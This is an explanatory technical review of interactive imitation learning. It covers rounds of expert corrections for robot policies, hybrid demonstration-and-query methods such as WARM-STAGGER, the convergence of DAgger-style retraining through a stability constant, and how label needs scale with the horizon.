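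In *Pixel-UMI*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) report that each round of corrections let a robot's policy complete more stages of its task, so the next corrections dealt with later failures. The two-armed mobile robot had to fold a cardboard box and hang up a jacket. They first trained a policy for each task on human demonstrations, 393 for the box and 261 for the jacket. An operator then watched the robot and corrected its errors, which gave 60 successful rollouts per task in each of two rounds. Average task progress, which gives partial credit for completed stages, rose from 6.82 per cent to 50.68 per cent after the first round and 79.77 per cent after the second. Liu and colleagues expect tasks with more stages to need more rounds. The scores, from 20 trials per policy, would also fit a policy that improved evenly at every stage, so the evidence for the shift to later failures is what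 the researchers saw in the rollouts.

Success rates in *DreamVLA* (2026) also fit the ten-stage picture. The paper tested a simulated humanoid robot on four tasks, with 100 random settings per task, and added 200 successful corrective trajectories per round. Over three rounds, success rose from 0 to 17, 30 and 54 per cent on one task, and from 0 to 1, 7 and 18 per cent on another. A policy trained on the same total of 800 trajectories, all from the expert alone, still scored 0 on both. On the other two tasks, where the first policy already succeeded more than half the time, three rounds added only 9 or 10 percentage points.

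Later rounds of retraining do not always expose many new coverage gaps. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), success on 511 test scenes rose from 66.7 to 87.1 per cent in the first round of DAgger, then to 89.0 and 90.7 per cent in the next two. Each round added between 27,000 and 31,000 labels, yet the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the last two gains include zero. One likely reason is that the task is short, with only about 13 valid labels per expert rollout, so it has few late stages that an early policy could fail to reach.

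*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) points out that people collect extra demonstrations independently of the current policy, so the demonstrations do not adapt as the policy's failures and coverage gaps change from stage to stage. In the paper's tests, a policy trained with corrections outperformed one trained on demonstrations alone at equal budgets of 250 and 300 episodes, on all four tasks where an operator could take over.

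### Weak early policies use up labels

A poor policy visits states that a better one avoids. Suppose a driving policy leaves the road at step 20 of a 100-step rollout and spends the other 80 steps in a ditch. If the expert labels the whole rollout, 80 of the 100 labels are for the ditch. The next policy stays on the road at step 20 and avoids the ditch, but it has no labels for the states it reaches instead. In Super Mario Bros., early policies got stuck against an obstacle and similarly filled DAgger's dataset with states from that spot.

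*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2025) compares two ways of using expert labels on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with rollouts of up to 1,000 steps. In TRAGGER, the expert labels every state of a rollout before the learner retrains. In STAGGER, the expert labels one state, chosen at random from the rollout, and the learner retrains immediately. A random state from the car's rollout would also be in the ditch four times out of five, but the learner would use one label on that policy instead of a hundred.

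With the same number of labels, TRAGGER did much worse than STAGGER on the Ant and HalfCheetah robots. Li and Zhang attribute this to the cold-start problem, in which the first policies cover the useful states poorly but TRAGGER still has to follow their rollouts to the end. The difference was smaller for Hopper and Walker2D, where the simulator stops the rollout when the robot fails, which cuts off the least useful states.

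### A small model trades old regions for new ones

A model with limited capacity may get worse on the old labels when it fits the new ones. Suppose the kart's model has to use the same steering value on two bends, although the human steers 0.2 on the first and 0.6 on the second. With squared loss, the best single value is the average of the labels. Early policies rarely get past the first bend, so the data contain 900 labels for the first bend and 100 for the second, and the policy steers 0.24. That is nearly right for the first bend, so the kart now gets through it and spends most of its time on the second. The next round adds 100 labels for the first bend and 900 for the second. The average over both rounds rises to 0.40, and the error on the first bend grows from 0.04 to 0.20.

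The first bend has a thousand labels, so it is not a coverage gap. But the kart now leaves it at the wrong angle and may reach states that have no labels.

The pooled data also reflect how often earlier policies visited each state. If the kart continued to spend 90 per cent of its time on the second bend, the best single value for the states it visits would be 0.56. Nine rounds with that split would bring the pooled average only to 0.53, because the first round's labels still count as much as any others.

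Old data can help a more flexible model. Liu and colleagues trained policies on all the robot rollouts, with and without the original human demonstrations. Leaving out the demonstrations reduced average task progress from 79.77 to 73.41 per cent. For the box task, the demonstrations made up 393 of the 513 trajectories. The policy was a neural network with a pretrained vision model and could presumably fit both kinds of data.

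### An expert who acts hides what the learner would do

When the expert takes some of the actions during data collection, the rollouts miss states that the learner would reach on its own. Suppose the learner drifts onto the verge of the road after ten consecutive steering commands, but a single expert command along the way would prevent this. If the expert acts with probability β at each step, only a fraction (1 − β)^10 of these drifts reach the verge.

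If β starts at 1 and halves every round, the learner completes 0.1 per cent of its drifts in round 2, 5.6 per cent in round 3, 26 per cent in round 4 and 52 per cent in round 5. The verge would therefore look like a new gap in round 4 even if the learner's steering had not changed since round 2. For T = 100, β is too large in all these rounds for the 2Tβ lemma to rule this out.

An operator who takes over a robot before it fails has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues used only corrected rollouts that ended in success, so even the first round included the last stages of the task. But the robot often reached those stages from positions that the operator had helped to set up. This may be why the robot still failed there in the second round.

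### Rare states escape the sample

If the learner visits a state in 1 per cent of rollouts, the probability that the state never appears in 100 rollouts is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Reducing this probability below 5 per cent takes 299 rollouts. If a task has fifty such states, 100 rollouts will miss about 18 of them on average.

Retraining makes rare states easier to miss because a rollout can only reach states that its own policy visits. Suppose the learner collects 100 rollouts in 20 rounds of five, and only the latest policy visits a certain state, in 1 per cent of its rollouts. The five latest rollouts will all miss that state with probability 0.95. A rare state can also first appear in a late round even if every policy was equally likely to visit it, so a late first appearance does not prove that retraining created the gap.

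Small samples also make it hard to tell when the gaps have closed. *Recova* (2026) followed a robot through four rounds of DAgger on a task of drawing a mahjong tile. A human took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. That is a large improvement, but a problem that occurs in one out of ten episodes would have a 48% chance of not appearing in seven episodes.

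### A cliff, a slope and a rest area

Li and Zhang constructed a task in which neither demonstrations nor queries alone close the gaps efficiently, but a combination of the two does. The learner moves between four kinds of place:

| Place | Number of states | After the expert's action | After any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff edge | N₀ | Stays on the edge, or sometimes slides onto the slope | Fatal state |
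| Safe slope | N₁ | Back to the edge | Rest area |
| Rest area | 1 | Back to the edge | Stays in the rest area |
| Fatal state | 1 | No way out | No way out |

The learner earns one point for each step on the edge or the slope, and one for taking the expert's action in the rest area. Rollouts start on the edge or, less often, on the slope. Li and Zhang assume the learner copies the expert exactly in labelled states and picks an action at random everywhere else. There are at least 10T possible actions, so a random guess is almost always wrong.

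The expert never makes a mistake on the slope, so it never enters the rest area, and a behaviour clone gets no labels there however many demonstrations it sees. When the clone reaches an unlabelled part of the slope, it takes a wrong action, lands in the rest area and usually stays there until the rollout ends. To avoid this, the clone needs labels for nearly the whole slope, but the expert spends only about eight steps of each rollout there. With fewer than N₁/160 expert rollouts, there is at least a 50% chance that nine tenths of the slope remains unlabelled and that the clone scores at least T/2 points less than the expert.

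STAGGER has the opposite difficulty. Its first policies usually start on an unlabelled part of the edge, choose a wrong action and spend the other T − 1 steps in the fatal state. A state picked at random from such a rollout is almost certainly the fatal one, where no action makes a difference. Each query labels a new edge state with probability at most 2/T. After TN₀/12 queries, STAGGER has labelled less than a third of the edge with probability at least 1/2. In that case, it falls at the first step in most rollouts and also loses at least T/2 points on average.

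The remedy is WARM-STAGGER, which starts from expert demonstrations and then queries as STAGGER does. It considers only policies that agree with every demonstration. A few expert rollouts cover the edge, so the learner no longer falls off and soon slides onto the slope. There it reaches an unlabelled state, chooses the wrong action and gets stuck in the rest area. It spends most of the rollout in that one state, so a random query probably selects it. Li and Zhang calculate that the chance is more than 0.4 per rollout, and therefore more than 0.78 over three. With this label, the learner can leave the rest area whenever it gets there. Most of the slope remains a coverage gap, but mistakes there no longer lower the score.

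The formulas in the proof give the following numbers for 200 edge states and 32,000 slope states, the fewest slope states the proof allows for that many edge states. "Not enough" means at least a 50% chance of losing half the points or more, and "enough" means at least a 50% chance of matching the expert.

| Number of expert labels | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, not enough | 19,900 | 199,000 |
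| STAGGER, not enough | 1,666 | 16,666 |
| WARM-STAGGER, enough | 1,700 from demonstrations, 3 from queries | 2,000 from demonstrations, 3 from queries |

At T = 100, the proven minimum number of labels for STAGGER is about the same as the total for WARM-STAGGER, so the calculation establishes an advantage over pure querying only for longer horizons. At T = 1,000, STAGGER needs at least eight times as many labels as WARM-STAGGER.

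Li and Zhang's Theorem 7 gives the general result. For large enough S and T, there is a task with S states on which cloning falls short of the expert by an amount proportional to T, even with a number of expert rollouts proportional to S. On the same task, STAGGER falls short by a similar amount even with a number of queries proportional to TS. WARM-STAGGER matches the expert with about S/T rollouts, up to a logarithmic factor, and a constant number of queries. If a query costs C times as much as a label from a demonstration, the total costs are of order TS for cloning, CTS for pure querying and S + C for the combination, ignoring logarithms.

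The theorem proves that such tasks exist, not that they are common. The learner in the theorem does not generalise at all, so a label for one slope state does not help it in the next. A kart policy that learns to steer back from one point on the verge will probably also act sensibly a metre further on, so every method would need fewer labels.

### A fallback guarantee

For ordinary tasks, Li and Zhang prove a weaker result, Theorem 5, which limits how much worse the combination can be than either source alone. It assumes that the expert is deterministic and realizable. Let N_off be the number of expert rollouts and N_int the number of queries, and let R be the highest total reward a rollout can earn. With probability at least 1 − δ, WARM-STAGGER's shortfall from the expert is at most of order

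min { R · log(B̃/δ) / N_off , μT · log(B_bc/δ) / N_int }.

B_bc is the number of policies in the learner's class that agree with all the demonstrations. B̃ is the number of policies one can make by choosing a member of the class separately for each step.

The second term is STAGGER's bound applied to a smaller class. The demonstrations rule out some policies but never the expert's, so they can only improve this term. The first term comes from the analysis of behaviour cloning. Every policy that WARM-STAGGER tries agrees with the demonstrations, so behaviour cloning on the same data could also have returned it. But the learner mixes policies at every step, and all the combinations must be counted in the proof. If the original class has B policies, B̃ can be as large as B^T, which makes the logarithm up to T times larger than in the bound for cloning. In that case, the guarantee relative to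 cloning is much weaker than the guarantee relative to STAGGER. Li and Zhang conjecture that log B would be enough.

One could also compare the two bounds and use the method with the smaller one, but this requires knowing R and μ in advance, whereas WARM-STAGGER does not.

### Coverage in the simulation

Li and Zhang also simulated the cliff task and tracked the score and the share of edge and slope states covered as the number of labels grew. They used 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states, T = 100 and a 0.08 probability of sliding from the edge to the slope, and averaged the results over 200 runs. Only steps on the edge earned points. The slope has far fewer states than the theorem requires, so the simulation tests the mechanism under different conditions from the proof.

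Behaviour cloning improved slowly. Even when its data covered 80 per cent of the slope, it did badly because it had no label for the rest area. STAGGER was slow to cover the edge. WARM-STAGGER's results depended on how many demonstration labels it started with. With 200, it still had to explore the edge, but with 800 it was clearly more efficient than behaviour cloning or STAGGER alone. With 3,200, it improved as soon as it had queried the rest area, and then covered the slope faster than the expert's own rollouts would have.

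Arithmetic with the same settings suggests why 800 labels made such a difference. The expert spends about 93 per cent of its steps on the edge, in a random edge state each time, so on average 200 labels cover about 60 per cent of the edge and 800 cover about 98 per cent. The learner has to reach the slope before it can discover the rest area. If it always falls at the first unlabelled edge state, it reaches the slope before falling in about 11 per cent of rollouts with 200 labels and 76 per cent with 800.

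### The hybrid on simulated robots

The advantage was smaller in the MuJoCo experiments. Li and Zhang allowed 400 labels for Hopper and Ant and 1,200 for HalfCheetah and Walker2D, and took an eighth, a quarter or half of them from demonstrations. They used neural networks as experts and ran each method with ten random seeds.

When a query counted the same as a demonstration label against the labeling budget, WARM-STAGGER performed about as well as STAGGER and outperformed it on Ant. When a query counted twice as much, WARM-STAGGER with a suitable share of demonstrations outperformed both cloning and STAGGER on the four robots. Larger budgets, of 2,000 and 4,000 labels, gave similar results. The best share was clear only after the runs, and the theory gives no rule for choosing it in advance. The theorems also cover only discrete actions, while the robots' actions are continuous.

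## Do the repeated rounds converge, or can retraining make the policy worse?

DAgger's guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence. The last policy may still be bad, and the state distribution may keep changing from round to round. Either can happen without the other, since a learner can alternate between two good routes forever or settle on a bad one.

*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) explains why many practitioners return the last policy instead of the best one. Finding the best of N policies in a stochastic task requires either storing them all and testing each on a large new dataset, or collecting enough data in every round to evaluate that round's policy. With m samples per round, selecting the best policy adds an error of order 1/m, which more rounds do not reduce. The last policy has also trained on all the labels, and some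 practitioners report good results with it. Returning it makes sense in ordinary supervised learning, where all the data come from one distribution, but in DAgger the distribution changes with the policy.

### A two-step task

Cheng and Boots give an example with a single adjustable number. The state starts at 0. The learner's first action moves it to a new state, equal to θ times that action, where θ is a fixed property of the task. The cost is the squared difference between this new state and the second action. The expert always picks an action equal to the current state, so it pays nothing. The learner has to use the same number, x, for both actions. It therefore reaches the state θx and pays

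J(x) = (θx − x)² = (θ − 1)²x².

The policy x = 0 is perfect, but Cheng and Boots start the learner at x₁ = 1 to imitate the small numerical errors that would keep a real program from starting at exactly zero. They then run AggreVaTe, a method related to DAgger that trains on costs. Only the second step has a cost, so only the second action matters in training.

In round n, the learner reaches the state θxₙ, where the right action is θxₙ. The training loss for that round is (x − θxₙ)², and the number that minimises the sum of these losses is the average of the right actions so far:

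xₙ₊₁ = θ · (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n.

| Round | Policy, θ = 10 | Cost, θ = 10 | Policy, θ = 0.5 | Cost, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 10 | 8,100 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 55 | 245,025 | 0.375 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 220 | 3,920,400 | 0.3125 | 0.024 |

With θ = 10, every label is correct and every round of training finds the exact minimum, yet each policy is worse than the one before. The first policy reaches the state 10, where the right action is 10. But a learner that also takes the action 10 at the first step ends up in the state 100. With θ = 0.5, the same feedback shrinks the error, and the policies approach the perfect one. (If training also counted disagreements at the first step, where the expert's action is 0, the multiplier would be θ/2, so a learner with θ = 10 would still diverge.)

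The guarantee for the best policy doesn't help here, because no single policy fits the states from all the rounds. After four rounds with θ = 10, the right actions were 10, 100, 550 and 2,200. The best single number is 715, with an average squared error of about 777,000, even though the perfect policy was available throughout. Gradient descent on J(x) would easily find x = 0, but it requires information about how the second state depends on x, which an imitation learner doesn't have.

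### The stability constant

To extend the example to other tasks, let F(y, x) be the average loss of policy x on the states that policy y visits. During a round of training, y is fixed and the learner adjusts x. Two properties of F matter:

- The curvature, κ, is the least amount by which the slope of the loss in x increases per unit of x. A positive κ means that the loss is strongly convex.
- The sensitivity, L, is the most that this slope can change per unit of change in y, the policy that collects the data.

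The stability constant is θ = L/κ. The papers mostly write L as β and κ as α. In the two-step task, the slope is 2(x − θy), so κ = 2 and L = 2θ, and L/κ equals the θ in the example.

If the data-collecting policy moves a distance d, the slope at the old minimum changes by at most Ld. Since the slope changes by at least κ per unit of x, the new minimum is at most Ld/κ = θd away. When θ is below 1, the best policy for the new data therefore moves less than the data-collecting policy did. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, compare this to a pursuit in which the target is slower than the pursuer.

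Sensitivity depends mostly on the task. A small change in steering affects a fast car's later states more than a slow car's, so L is higher for the fast car. The designer has more control over the curvature, through the choice of loss.

### A bound for the last policy

When the learner knows each round's loss exactly, Cheng and Boots prove that

loss of policy N on its own states ≤ ε̃ + (θe^(1−θ)G)² / (2κ) · N^(−2(1−θ)).

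G is the steepest slope of the loss. For the states visited by any one policy, some policy in the learner's class has a loss of at most ε̃. This requirement is weaker than the earlier one because no single policy has to fit the states of all the rounds at once. In the two-step task, ε̃ is zero. With AggreVaTe's loss, the extra task cost is at most T times the right-hand side.

The proof follows Sₙ, the average distance between policy n and all the earlier ones. Policy n minimises the loss on the pooled data from the earlier rounds, and round n adds one more batch to the pool. The new batch's slope differs from the pool's average slope by at most L·Sₙ. The pool of n batches has a total curvature of at least nκ, so retraining moves the policy by at most θSₙ/n. It follows that

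Sₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 − (1 − θ)/n) · Sₙ.

When θ is below 1, Sₙ shrinks roughly as n^(−(1−θ)). The policy's excess loss on its own states is at most L²Sₙ²/(2κ), which gives the exponent in the bound. The steps between successive policies also add up to a finite distance, so the sequence converges. If the state distribution changes continuously with the policy, it converges too.

Convergence can be very slow. To cut the second term of the bound to a tenth, the learner needs ten times as many rounds if θ = 0.5, but 100,000 times as many if θ = 0.9. Cheng and Boots show that this rate can't be improved in general, because the two-step task attains it. In that task with θ = 0.9, x takes about 530 rounds to fall from 1 to 0.5.

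In practice, the learner estimates the loss in each round from samples. If every round has m₀ samples, the bound contains an error term of order 1/m₀ that does not shrink with more rounds. This error is comparable to the error from choosing the best policy by testing, so keeping the last policy avoids the testing but isn't more accurate. Collecting more samples in later rounds reduces the error. If round n has m₀nʳ samples, with r = 2 − 2θ, the bound reaches the same rate in N as before, up to logarithmic factors. For θ = 0.5 and ten samples in the first round, this means 200 samples in round 20 and 2,100 over all 20 rounds, compared with 200 at a constant ten per round.

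### Restoring stability, and what it costs

One way to lower θ is to let the expert take some of the actions during data collection, an option Ross and colleagues proposed in DAgger. Cheng and Boots prove that if the expert acts with a constant probability β at each step, L falls to (1 − β^T)L. This is because the expert takes every action in a rollout with probability β^T, and the learner's policy doesn't affect those rollouts.

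This result is of little use for long tasks. With T = 100 and a θ of only 1.1, β would have to exceed 0.976 to bring θ below 1. The bound also gains a β term like the one in DAgger's guarantee, and at such a high β that term makes the bound uninformative. This is a worst-case calculation, so mixing may stabilise real tasks with a much smaller share of expert actions.

A more useful method is to add to the loss a regularisation term with weight λ and curvature of at least κ. This raises the curvature of the loss to at least (1 + λ)κ and lowers the stability constant to θ/(1 + λ), so any λ above θ − 1 brings the constant below 1. Cheng and Boots suggest using the imitation loss on the expert's own states as the added term, which amounts to mixing demonstrations into the training data.

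In the two-step task with θ = 10, suppose the learner gives the expert's data 19 times the weight of its own in every round. The expert stays at 0 and takes the action 0, so its data pull x towards 0. Each new policy is then 10/20 = 0.5 times the average of the earlier ones, so the sequence is 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125. Keeping the first round's demonstrations, as DAgger usually does, would not stabilise training in this way, because their share of the data falls to 1/N instead of staying at the required 95 per cent.

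The regularisation does no harm in this example, because x = 0 is right for both sets of states. When no policy fits both, most of the training effort goes into states the learner may rarely visit, which is also the weakness of behaviour cloning. Cheng and Boots's bound therefore grows by a factor of 1 + λ, or 20 here. The factor is smaller if a low loss on the expert's states also limits the loss on the learner's own. If the loss on the learner's states is never more than five times the loss on the expert's, the factor is about 4.

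### Unstable learning on simulated robots

Lee and colleagues restate these results in terms of dynamic regret, which measures the learner's performance round by round. They argue that ordinary regret is a poor guide for robots. For example, a self-driving car that follows lanes well could have low average regret but still be much worse at avoiding collisions than it could be. They prove that if θ is below 1, exactly one policy is optimal on the states it visits itself, and DAgger's average dynamic regret tends to zero. The starting policy then doesn't affect where the learner ends up.

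They looked for settings outside this safe range in which DAgger would not converge. In one task, a linear policy pushed a cart left or right to balance a pole, for 100 rounds of 200 steps each. The policy's cost approached the expert's when the pushes were weak, but when they were five times as strong, the cost jumped up and down from round to round and the regret did not always converge. This is what one would expect from the theory, because stronger pushes make later states more sensitive to the policy.

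Lee and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive On-Policy Regularization, estimates θ during training by dividing the distance between the best policies for two successive rounds by the distance between the policies the learner ran. When the estimate is above 1, the method strengthens a penalty on large weights. This made DAgger's cost steadier in most of ten cart-pole tests with different starting angles. On a simulated two-legged walker with five times the normal force, average dynamic regret converged to zero with the method but not without it.

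On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the method also reduced the fluctuations, but the robot travelled less far on average. The penalty pulls the policy's weights towards zero, and if it is too strong, the policy converges to one that barely imitates the expert. The experiments show that retraining can make a policy worse for many rounds, but not how common this is, because Lee and colleagues chose the settings to cause problems and used only linear policies in simulators without randomness.

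### Policies that are their own best response

In *Online Learning with Continuous Variations*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2019) treat imitation as a case of what they call continuous online learning, where the loss in each round depends only on the learner's current choice and changes smoothly with it. They prove that keeping dynamic regret low in these problems is equivalent to finding an equilibrium, which in imitation is a policy that does at least as well as any other on the states it visits. In general, this is as hard as finding equilibria in games, an obstacle that LOGGER's mixtures also face.

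The problem's difficulty depends on the stability constant. If L is zero, the policy has no effect on the data, and the problem is ordinary supervised learning. If θ is below 1, the learner can retrain on the latest round's data alone. Cheng and colleagues have an algorithm for θ = 1 but know of no efficient one that works for all problems with θ above 1.

Retraining on only the latest data multiplies x by θ in every round of the two-step task. With θ = 0.5, x is below 0.01 by the eighth policy, whereas the learner that pools all its data needs about 3,200 rounds. The old labels slow the pooled learner because the expert gave them in response to the mistakes of earlier, worse policies. In a task with random variation, however, discarding old labels would make each round's estimate noisier.

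A θ below 1 is sufficient but not necessary for convergence, as Cheng and colleagues stress, because the direction of the feedback matters as well as its size. If the multiplier in the two-step task is −2, the stability constant is 2, yet the learner that pools its data produces 1, −2, 1, 0 and then stays at 0, the perfect policy. Successive overshoots have opposite signs, so averaging cancels them. The learner that uses only the latest data produces 1, −2, 4, −8 and diverges.

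Some imitation algorithms take only one gradient step on each round's loss instead of retraining fully. *Continuous Online Learning and New Insights to Online Imitation Learning* (Lee, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) proves that a θ below 1 is enough for these algorithms too, provided the steps are small. An earlier result also required a condition on the shape of the loss. With exact losses, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. With sampled losses, the paper guarantees that average dynamic regret falls as 1/√N.

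### The same condition outside imitation

Performative prediction studies models whose predictions change the data they later receive, as when a traffic forecast changes which roads people take. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) analyses a model that retrains on the newest data in every round. Let ε measure how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model. Retraining converges to a single stable point, meaning a model that is optimal for the data it produces, if ε times the loss's smoothness constant is less than the loss's curvature. That product corresponds to L, so the condition is again θ < 1. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the assumptions about curvature, smoothness or sensitivity fails.

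*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the condition when only part of the data depends on the model. If a share w does not depend on it, the ratio is multiplied by 1 − w. Expert demonstrations stabilise imitation in the same way. In the example above, they made up 95 per cent of the data, which lowered θ from 10 to 0.5.

A stable point need not be a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable point is the worst model available. A small change to the two-step task has the same result. The changed task keeps θ = 0.5, limits x to values between −1 and 1, and adds an error of 1 − y² in the states that policy y visits, as if the learner's camera were less reliable in some places than in others. No policy can avoid this error in those states, so retraining still produces the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.375 and so on towards 0. But a policy's loss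 on its own states is now 1 − 0.75x², which rises from 0.25 to 0.81, then to 0.89, and approaches its maximum of 1.

So the rounds can converge even when each one makes the policy worse. Cheng and Boots's bound still holds because ε̃ is 1 in this version of the task. The bound limits the last policy's loss only to what the policy class can achieve on the least favourable states that any policy visits.

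### Neural networks

The theory does not cover most current robot policies, because they are neural networks and lack the convexity it needs. Perdomo and colleagues prove that without strong convexity, repeated retraining may not converge even if the loss is very smooth and the model barely affects the data. A penalty on large weights restores convexity only if it is strong enough to outweigh the most negative curvature of the loss. A penalty that strong may dominate training, as seems to have happened on Hopper.

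The proofs for full retraining also assume that it finds the exact minimum of the training loss. Training a network twice on the same data from different random starting weights can produce two different policies, so the state distribution may change sharply even when the data have barely changed.

The assumption that states respond smoothly to the policy can fail for any kind of model. Lee and colleagues prove that it holds for linear systems with a ridge regression loss, and for certain tasks in which similar states and actions lead to similar next states. They acknowledge that the assumption excludes systems with discontinuous dynamics, such as a car heading straight for a tree, where a tiny change in steering determines whether it passes on the left or the right.

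Cheng and Boots suggest their analysis may help explain why AggreVaTe has worked well with neural networks, but they do not prove this. The robot policies described earlier improved over two to four rounds of corrections, which is too few to tell whether the sequence would have converged.

Instead of relying on the last policy, a user can test the candidates or draw one at random for each rollout, as in a version of DAgger that Li and Zhang analyse. With random draws, the expected cost is an average over the policies, so a single bad one has a limited effect, but the user has to store them all and some rollouts will go worse than others.

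## How many expert labels are needed, and when does querying beat plain demonstrations?

Researchers long believed that the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs grows with the square of the horizon, while the number of labelled rollouts a querying learner needs grows only linearly. A demonstration is one complete expert rollout, and n is the number of demonstrations.

Let Π be the policy class, the set of policies the learner can choose from, and let |Π| be the number of policies in it. The bounds contain its natural logarithm, log|Π|. If the class contains every way of assigning one of four actions to each of 20 states, |Π| is 4^20, about a trillion, but log|Π| is only 27.7. For infinite classes such as neural networks, other measures of size replace log|Π|.

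If the expert is realizable, standard supervised learning theory gives a policy cloned from n demonstrations an error rate ε of about log|Π|/n on the expert's states. The T²ε bound then limits the shortfall, the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's, to about T² log|Π|/n. For DAgger with n labelled rollouts, the bound is μT log|Π|/n. With T = 1,000, μ = 1 and the class above, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 10 would take about 2.8 million demonstrations but only 2,800 labelled rollouts, ignoring constants.

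### Cloning with log loss

Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the first of these numbers is far too high. They analyse cloning with the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. It is 0 if that probability is 1 and 0.69 if it is one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. If the expert is deterministic and realizable, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

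shortfall ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the highest total reward a rollout can earn. The horizon enters only through R and |Π|. If the learner uses one policy for all steps, |Π| need not grow with T. When each step earns up to one point, R equals T, and the number of demonstrations grows in proportion to T, as it does for DAgger. In the example it falls from 2.8 million to 2,800, again ignoring constants. When a task pays one point for success and nothing else, it does not depend on the horizon at all.

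The proof counts rollouts that contain a mistake instead of counting mistakes. In the simplest case, all the policies are deterministic and training picks one that agrees with every demonstration. If a policy has probability p of disagreeing with the expert at least once in an expert rollout, it agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). The probability that any policy at least this bad agrees with all n demonstrations is therefore at most |Π|e^(−pn), and setting this equal to δ gives p = log(|Π|/δ)/n.

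This p describes rollouts in which the expert acts, but it is the same when the learner acts, because the two policies reach the same states with the same probabilities until they first disagree, as in the proof of the T²ε bound. If they never disagree during a rollout, the learner earns what the expert would have earned. Otherwise it loses at most R, so its expected shortfall is at most Rp.

For policies that give probabilities, Foster and colleagues replace p with the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole rollouts. This distance is the sum, over all possible rollouts, of the squared difference between the square roots of the rollout's probabilities under the learner and the expert. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for ones with no overlap. Minimising log loss makes the distance small, and p is at most four times the distance.

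Both steps of the older argument are tight, but not for the same policy. Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in 1 per cent of its 1,000-step rollouts. If it disagrees at one step in each of these, ε is 0.00001 and T²ε is 10, the same as Rp. If it disagrees at all 1,000 steps, ε is 0.01 and T²ε is 10,000, though the shortfall can't exceed 10. The estimate ε ≈ log|Π|/n is accurate only when mistakes cluster in a few rollouts, as in the second case, and T²ε is accurate only when they are spread out, as in the first.

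The 0-1 loss gives the same rate under this simple proof's ideal conditions. Foster and colleagues prefer log loss because it also handles stochastic policies and tolerates imperfect training. If training misses the best possible log loss by a small amount per rollout, the shortfall grows by about R times that amount. With 0-1 loss, it can grow by RT times the error per step. Part of this difference comes from units, because Foster and colleagues average the 0-1 loss over steps but sum the log loss over the rollout.

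### Why queries do not help in general

Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any n and T, there is a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every learner has an expected shortfall of at least a constant times T/n. This holds even though μ is 1, and even for learners that know the dynamics and query the expert in every rollout.

A task with the same properties shows how this can happen. Suppose each rollout has a 1/n chance of an icy road and the road is otherwise dry, with no change during a rollout. The two candidate policies agree on dry roads and differ on ice, where each wrong action loses one point. With a large n, the learner has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no ice in n rollouts. It then has to guess, and if it guesses wrong it loses all T points whenever the road is icy. Its expected shortfall is about 0.37 × 0.5 × T/n, or 0.18T/n.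 Queries don't help because nothing the learner does makes ice more likely.

If we measure labelling effort by the number of labelled rollouts, no querying algorithm can improve on log-loss cloning for every policy class. This is a worst-case result, so querying may still help on a particular task.

### What happened when the horizon grew

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning experts in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari game where the player shoots enemies. They varied the task length, or horizon, from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was about 1. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the clone's shortfall in Walker2d was largely independent of the horizon. In BeamRider it shrank slightly as the horizon grew, possibly because longer demonstrations contain more labels.

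Two other tasks became harder with length. In one, a small language model had to close a sequence of three kinds of brackets in the right order, and with a fixed number of demonstrations its shortfall grew with the number of symbols. In the other, a car changing lanes to avoid obstacles did slightly worse over longer distances. Foster and colleagues attribute this to policy complexity, since completing a longer bracket sequence takes a more complex policy, which corresponds to a larger |Π|. They measured complexity roughly by multiplying the norms of the expert network's weight matrices. The logarithm of this product rose with the horizon, much more for brackets than for the car.

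The learner always had the same network architecture as the expert, so the expert was realizable. The experiments support the claim that a long horizon need not hurt cloning under these conditions, but they didn't include a learner that queried the expert. Square loss did about as well as log loss on Walker2d and the car task, so the choice of loss may matter less in practice than in the proof.

### Where interaction still saves rollouts

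A learner with a separate policy for each step, as in forward training, can gain a lot from queries. A label for a state at step 10 then doesn't help it in the same state at step 11, and log|Π| grows in proportion to T. For a log-loss version of DAgger, Foster and colleagues prove a bound of about

μ · (log|Π₁| + … + log|Π_T|) / n,

where Π_t contains the rules available at step t. For separate policies, the logarithms add up to log|Π|, so DAgger's bound is smaller than cloning's by a factor of R/μ. If all steps share one policy, each term can be as large as log|Π|, and the sum is T times larger. With R = T, DAgger's bound is then better only if μ is below 1.

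Rajaraman and colleagues had already proved this advantage in 2020 and 2021 for tabular tasks, which have few enough states to list in a table. When the learner fits a separate rule for each step, cloning's shortfall grows with T², while a querying learner's grows with μT. No method that uses only demonstrations can avoid the T² growth. With 20 states, T = 100 and μ = 1, reducing the shortfall to 1 takes about 200,000 demonstrations or 2,000 labelled rollouts, ignoring constants and logarithms. But virtually all practical imitation learning shares parameters across steps, as Foster and colleagues point out, instead of fitting a separate rule for each one.

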